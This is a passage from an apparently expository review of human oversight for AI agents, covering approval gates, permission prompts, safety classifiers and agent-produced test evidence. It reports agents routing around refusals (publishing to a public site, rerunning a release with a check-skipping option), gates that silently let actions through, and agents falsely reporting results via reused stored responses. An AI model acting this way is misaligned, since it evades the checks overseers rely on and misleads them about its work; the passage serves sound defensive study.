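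Given the plain record, eight models pointed to at least one correct passage in 34% to 55% of the sessions. With the record grouped into requests, actions and responses, and linked back to the source, the range rose to between 37% and 61%. Without the grouping, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest third of the records and 42% on the longest third, which people are least likely to read for themselves.

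Sun and colleagues tested only models, so we cannot infer from their results whether a person who received these pointers would decide better. The pointers might help, since participants in the programming study usually fixed a defect once they had evidence that revealed it. But a reviewer who trusts the pointers may stop looking elsewhere, and even with help the best models found no correct passage in 39% of the sessions.

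### Auditing the gate itself

Even a reviewer with good evidence can't prevent mistakes if the agent's work goes ahead whatever the reviewer decides. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building a queue that held certain decisions for a human. An audit found ways around it, including scripts that kept running when a component they needed was missing. The system also turned approved proposals into commands without validating them, so the command that ran could differ from the one the person had approved. The queue could show an approval for an action that had bypassed the person. In another of Jarmak's systems, a hook was supposed to stop the agent from changing code until it had reproduced the fault, but the hook let everything through on any machine that lacked a certain program.

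Jarmak proposes auditing a human gate by running it, not by reading the policy that describes it. Four questions, from a framework by Sterz and colleagues, guide the audit:

1. Can the person stop or change this exact action?
2. Can the person see the relevant evidence before deciding, including what the action will affect?
3. Can the person decide freely, without a default answer or an impossible queue pushing them to approve?
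4. Does the person know which risk they are there to catch, and are they prepared to look for it?

To answer the first question, an auditor works in a contained copy of the system and breaks each part of the gate in turn. The auditor then approves, rejects, edits and cancels actions, lets requests time out, reuses old approvals and tries other routes to the same result. After a rejection, every route to that result must fail. If the reviewer edits an action, the new version needs its own approval.

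Alternative routes matter more with an agent than with a machine, because an agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way. In one incident Anthropic reports from its own offices, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, described by Anthropic's engineers, an agent whose software release had failed a safety check ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Refusing the first command would not have prevented either outcome. Claude Code instructs the agent not to work around a refusal, but the agent can disobey that instruction, so the protection comes from sending the next attempt through the classifier too. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

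Permission prompts tend to fail on the second question. A prompt that shows a command to discard recent changes does not show whether the project contains unsaved work. The browser agent's users had the opposite problem, since the evidence was available but hard to find in a long record.

Records of past approvals can also mislead an auditor. Jarmak gives the example of a reviewer who approves every database query after correcting its target. The approval rate is 100%, but the agent would have made a serious mistake each time without the reviewer. Jarmak therefore counts corrections separately. Each kind of action also has its own record, because hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely change passwords.

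Jarmak admits that the evidence for this audit is thin. It consists of a conceptual framework that nobody has tested as a whole and Green's survey of oversight policies. Failures in Jarmak's own systems show that a gate can look sound while stopping nothing, but one person's systems cannot show how common this is. The audit also works best for code, where a reviewer can inspect the exact change, run it and postpone a decision, unlike someone supervising a moving vehicle.

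### When the agent supplies the evidence

An agent that writes a program can usually write its tests too, and some participants in the programming study relied on this. One asked the agent to generate tests and then ran them, and another copied in the requirements and told it to handle the difficult cases. Such tests can be useful, but they may share the code's mistakes. If the agent misreads the brief and leaves out refunds, its tests may also expect a total without refunds, and they will pass. The tests then come from the misreading they are supposed to catch, which breaks the requirement that evidence come from another source.

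Even tests that someone else wrote can miss a lot. For another part of AgentMonBench, Sun and colleagues changed five documented behaviours in each of 100 software projects and confirmed that the existing tests still passed. In one example, a program that should have compared answers exactly instead accepted answers with a similar meaning.

An agent's decision to submit its work is weaker evidence still. Jarmak reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks, as measured by an external test. An agent may submit its best attempt without claiming success, but a system that treated each of this model's submissions as a finished task would have been wrong more than half the time. Because the model always submitted, its submissions gave no information about whether it had solved a task (a likelihood ratio of 1).

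Agents also make more specific false reports. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, an agent logged that it had put three items in an online shopping cart when it had added only two, and the participant believed the log. Sun and colleagues describe a research task in which the agent's checks on its connection to an outside service all passed because they reused stored responses, although no live request had ever gone out. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, disclosed this only after the researchers added a review step that examined the records. They chose the case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

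People outside a project often cannot examine the work this way. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%, so a reader could inspect a system's code and still have to trust its results.

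#### Making the agent's evidence testable

The agent may produce evidence as long as something else checks whether the evidence is good. Ding and colleagues point to mathematical proof as the clearest case. An AI system can write the proof, and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step, accepts or rejects it regardless of the agent's confidence. The proof establishes only the statement as written, so a person still has to check that it is the right statement.

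Ordinary software rarely allows a proof, but two rules bring its tests closer to proof. The first is to run the tests on a machine the agent does not control, so that it cannot reuse old responses or edit the outcome. The second is to require that a test for a repair fail on the old code before it passes on the new. A test that passes on both has a likelihood ratio of 1. Sun and colleagues applied this rule to their benchmark, accepting an altered behaviour only when their test passed on the original program and failed on the altered one.

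The third rule is that someone other than the agent should supply the expected answer for at least the most important cases. A participant in the programming study did this after noticing that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, although the brief required the program to ignore case. The participant tested that requirement separately, and the code failed. Supplying the answer takes a few minutes for someone who has read the brief, which is far less work than reading all the code.

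### Denials, classifiers, prompts and evidence

Someone setting up an agent can choose among four controls. The table gives the best measurements from these studies, but they come from different tests, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Control | Who or what decides | Hazards that got through | Safe actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute denial | A rule written beforehand | 14% of tools in the forbidden category (Yan) | 4% of other tools |
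| Classifier | A second model | 11% of planted commands; 17% of 52 real cases (Anthropic) | 0.4% |
| Permission prompt | The user | 86% of planted commands (Anthropic); 40% of unrequested actions (Yan) | Every action waits for an answer |
| Required evidence | A result from outside the agent | Any hazard that the result cannot reveal | Safe work whose evidence is missing |

An absolute denial can still let prohibited actions through, because something has to recognise which actions it covers. Yan built a working system in which a model sorts an agent's tools into categories from their descriptions, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The model put some tools in the wrong category, so the rule did not apply to them. Its 14% error rate is probably higher than it would be for an ordinary set of tools, because Yan deliberately included ambiguous ones. Claude Code's "hard denies"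 have the same structure. The classifier must never approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, however clearly the user asks, but it must first detect that an action would do so. In Anthropic's earlier test on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, it missed 5.7%. A network block that stops all traffic to unknown addresses would need no such judgement, but it would also stop much legitimate work.

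The hard deny is strong mainly because a user who wants to send the file has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally. The decision is therefore not made at the prompt, where the agent has just proposed the action and one click would approve it.

The classifier has an advantage over prompts because it requires far fewer decisions from people. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 commands are dangerous. Prompts interrupt the user 10,000 times and, at the rate in Anthropic's experiment, stop one or two of the ten. The classifier blocks about nine of the ten, along with 40 safe commands, so about four out of five blocks are false. If the user had to review every block, they would learn to expect false alarms and might approve dangerous commands too, as Yan's referral group did about half the time. Claude Code usually returns the refusal to the agent first, and the agent often finds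 a safer way without involving anyone.

Denials, classifiers and prompts mostly determine whether an agent is allowed to do something, while required evidence, such as test results, shows whether its work is right. Test results can't establish that a user wants a database deleted, but other facts from outside the agent can improve decisions about permission. Anthropic now has its classifier check whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there, and whether there is unsaved work before the agent runs a command that could discard it. A user answering a prompt would have to remember to check these things, probably after answering many other prompts that day.

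Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its own experiment suggests that a prompt with an "approve" button would be a weak form of review. Jarmak suggests asking reviewers to predict which resources an action will affect, and to find how to undo it, before the system shows them the answers. Jarmak offers no trial of this method, and using it for every command would take far too long. It could suit the few commands that could destroy something, because a reviewer who has not read the command is unlikely to answer correctly.
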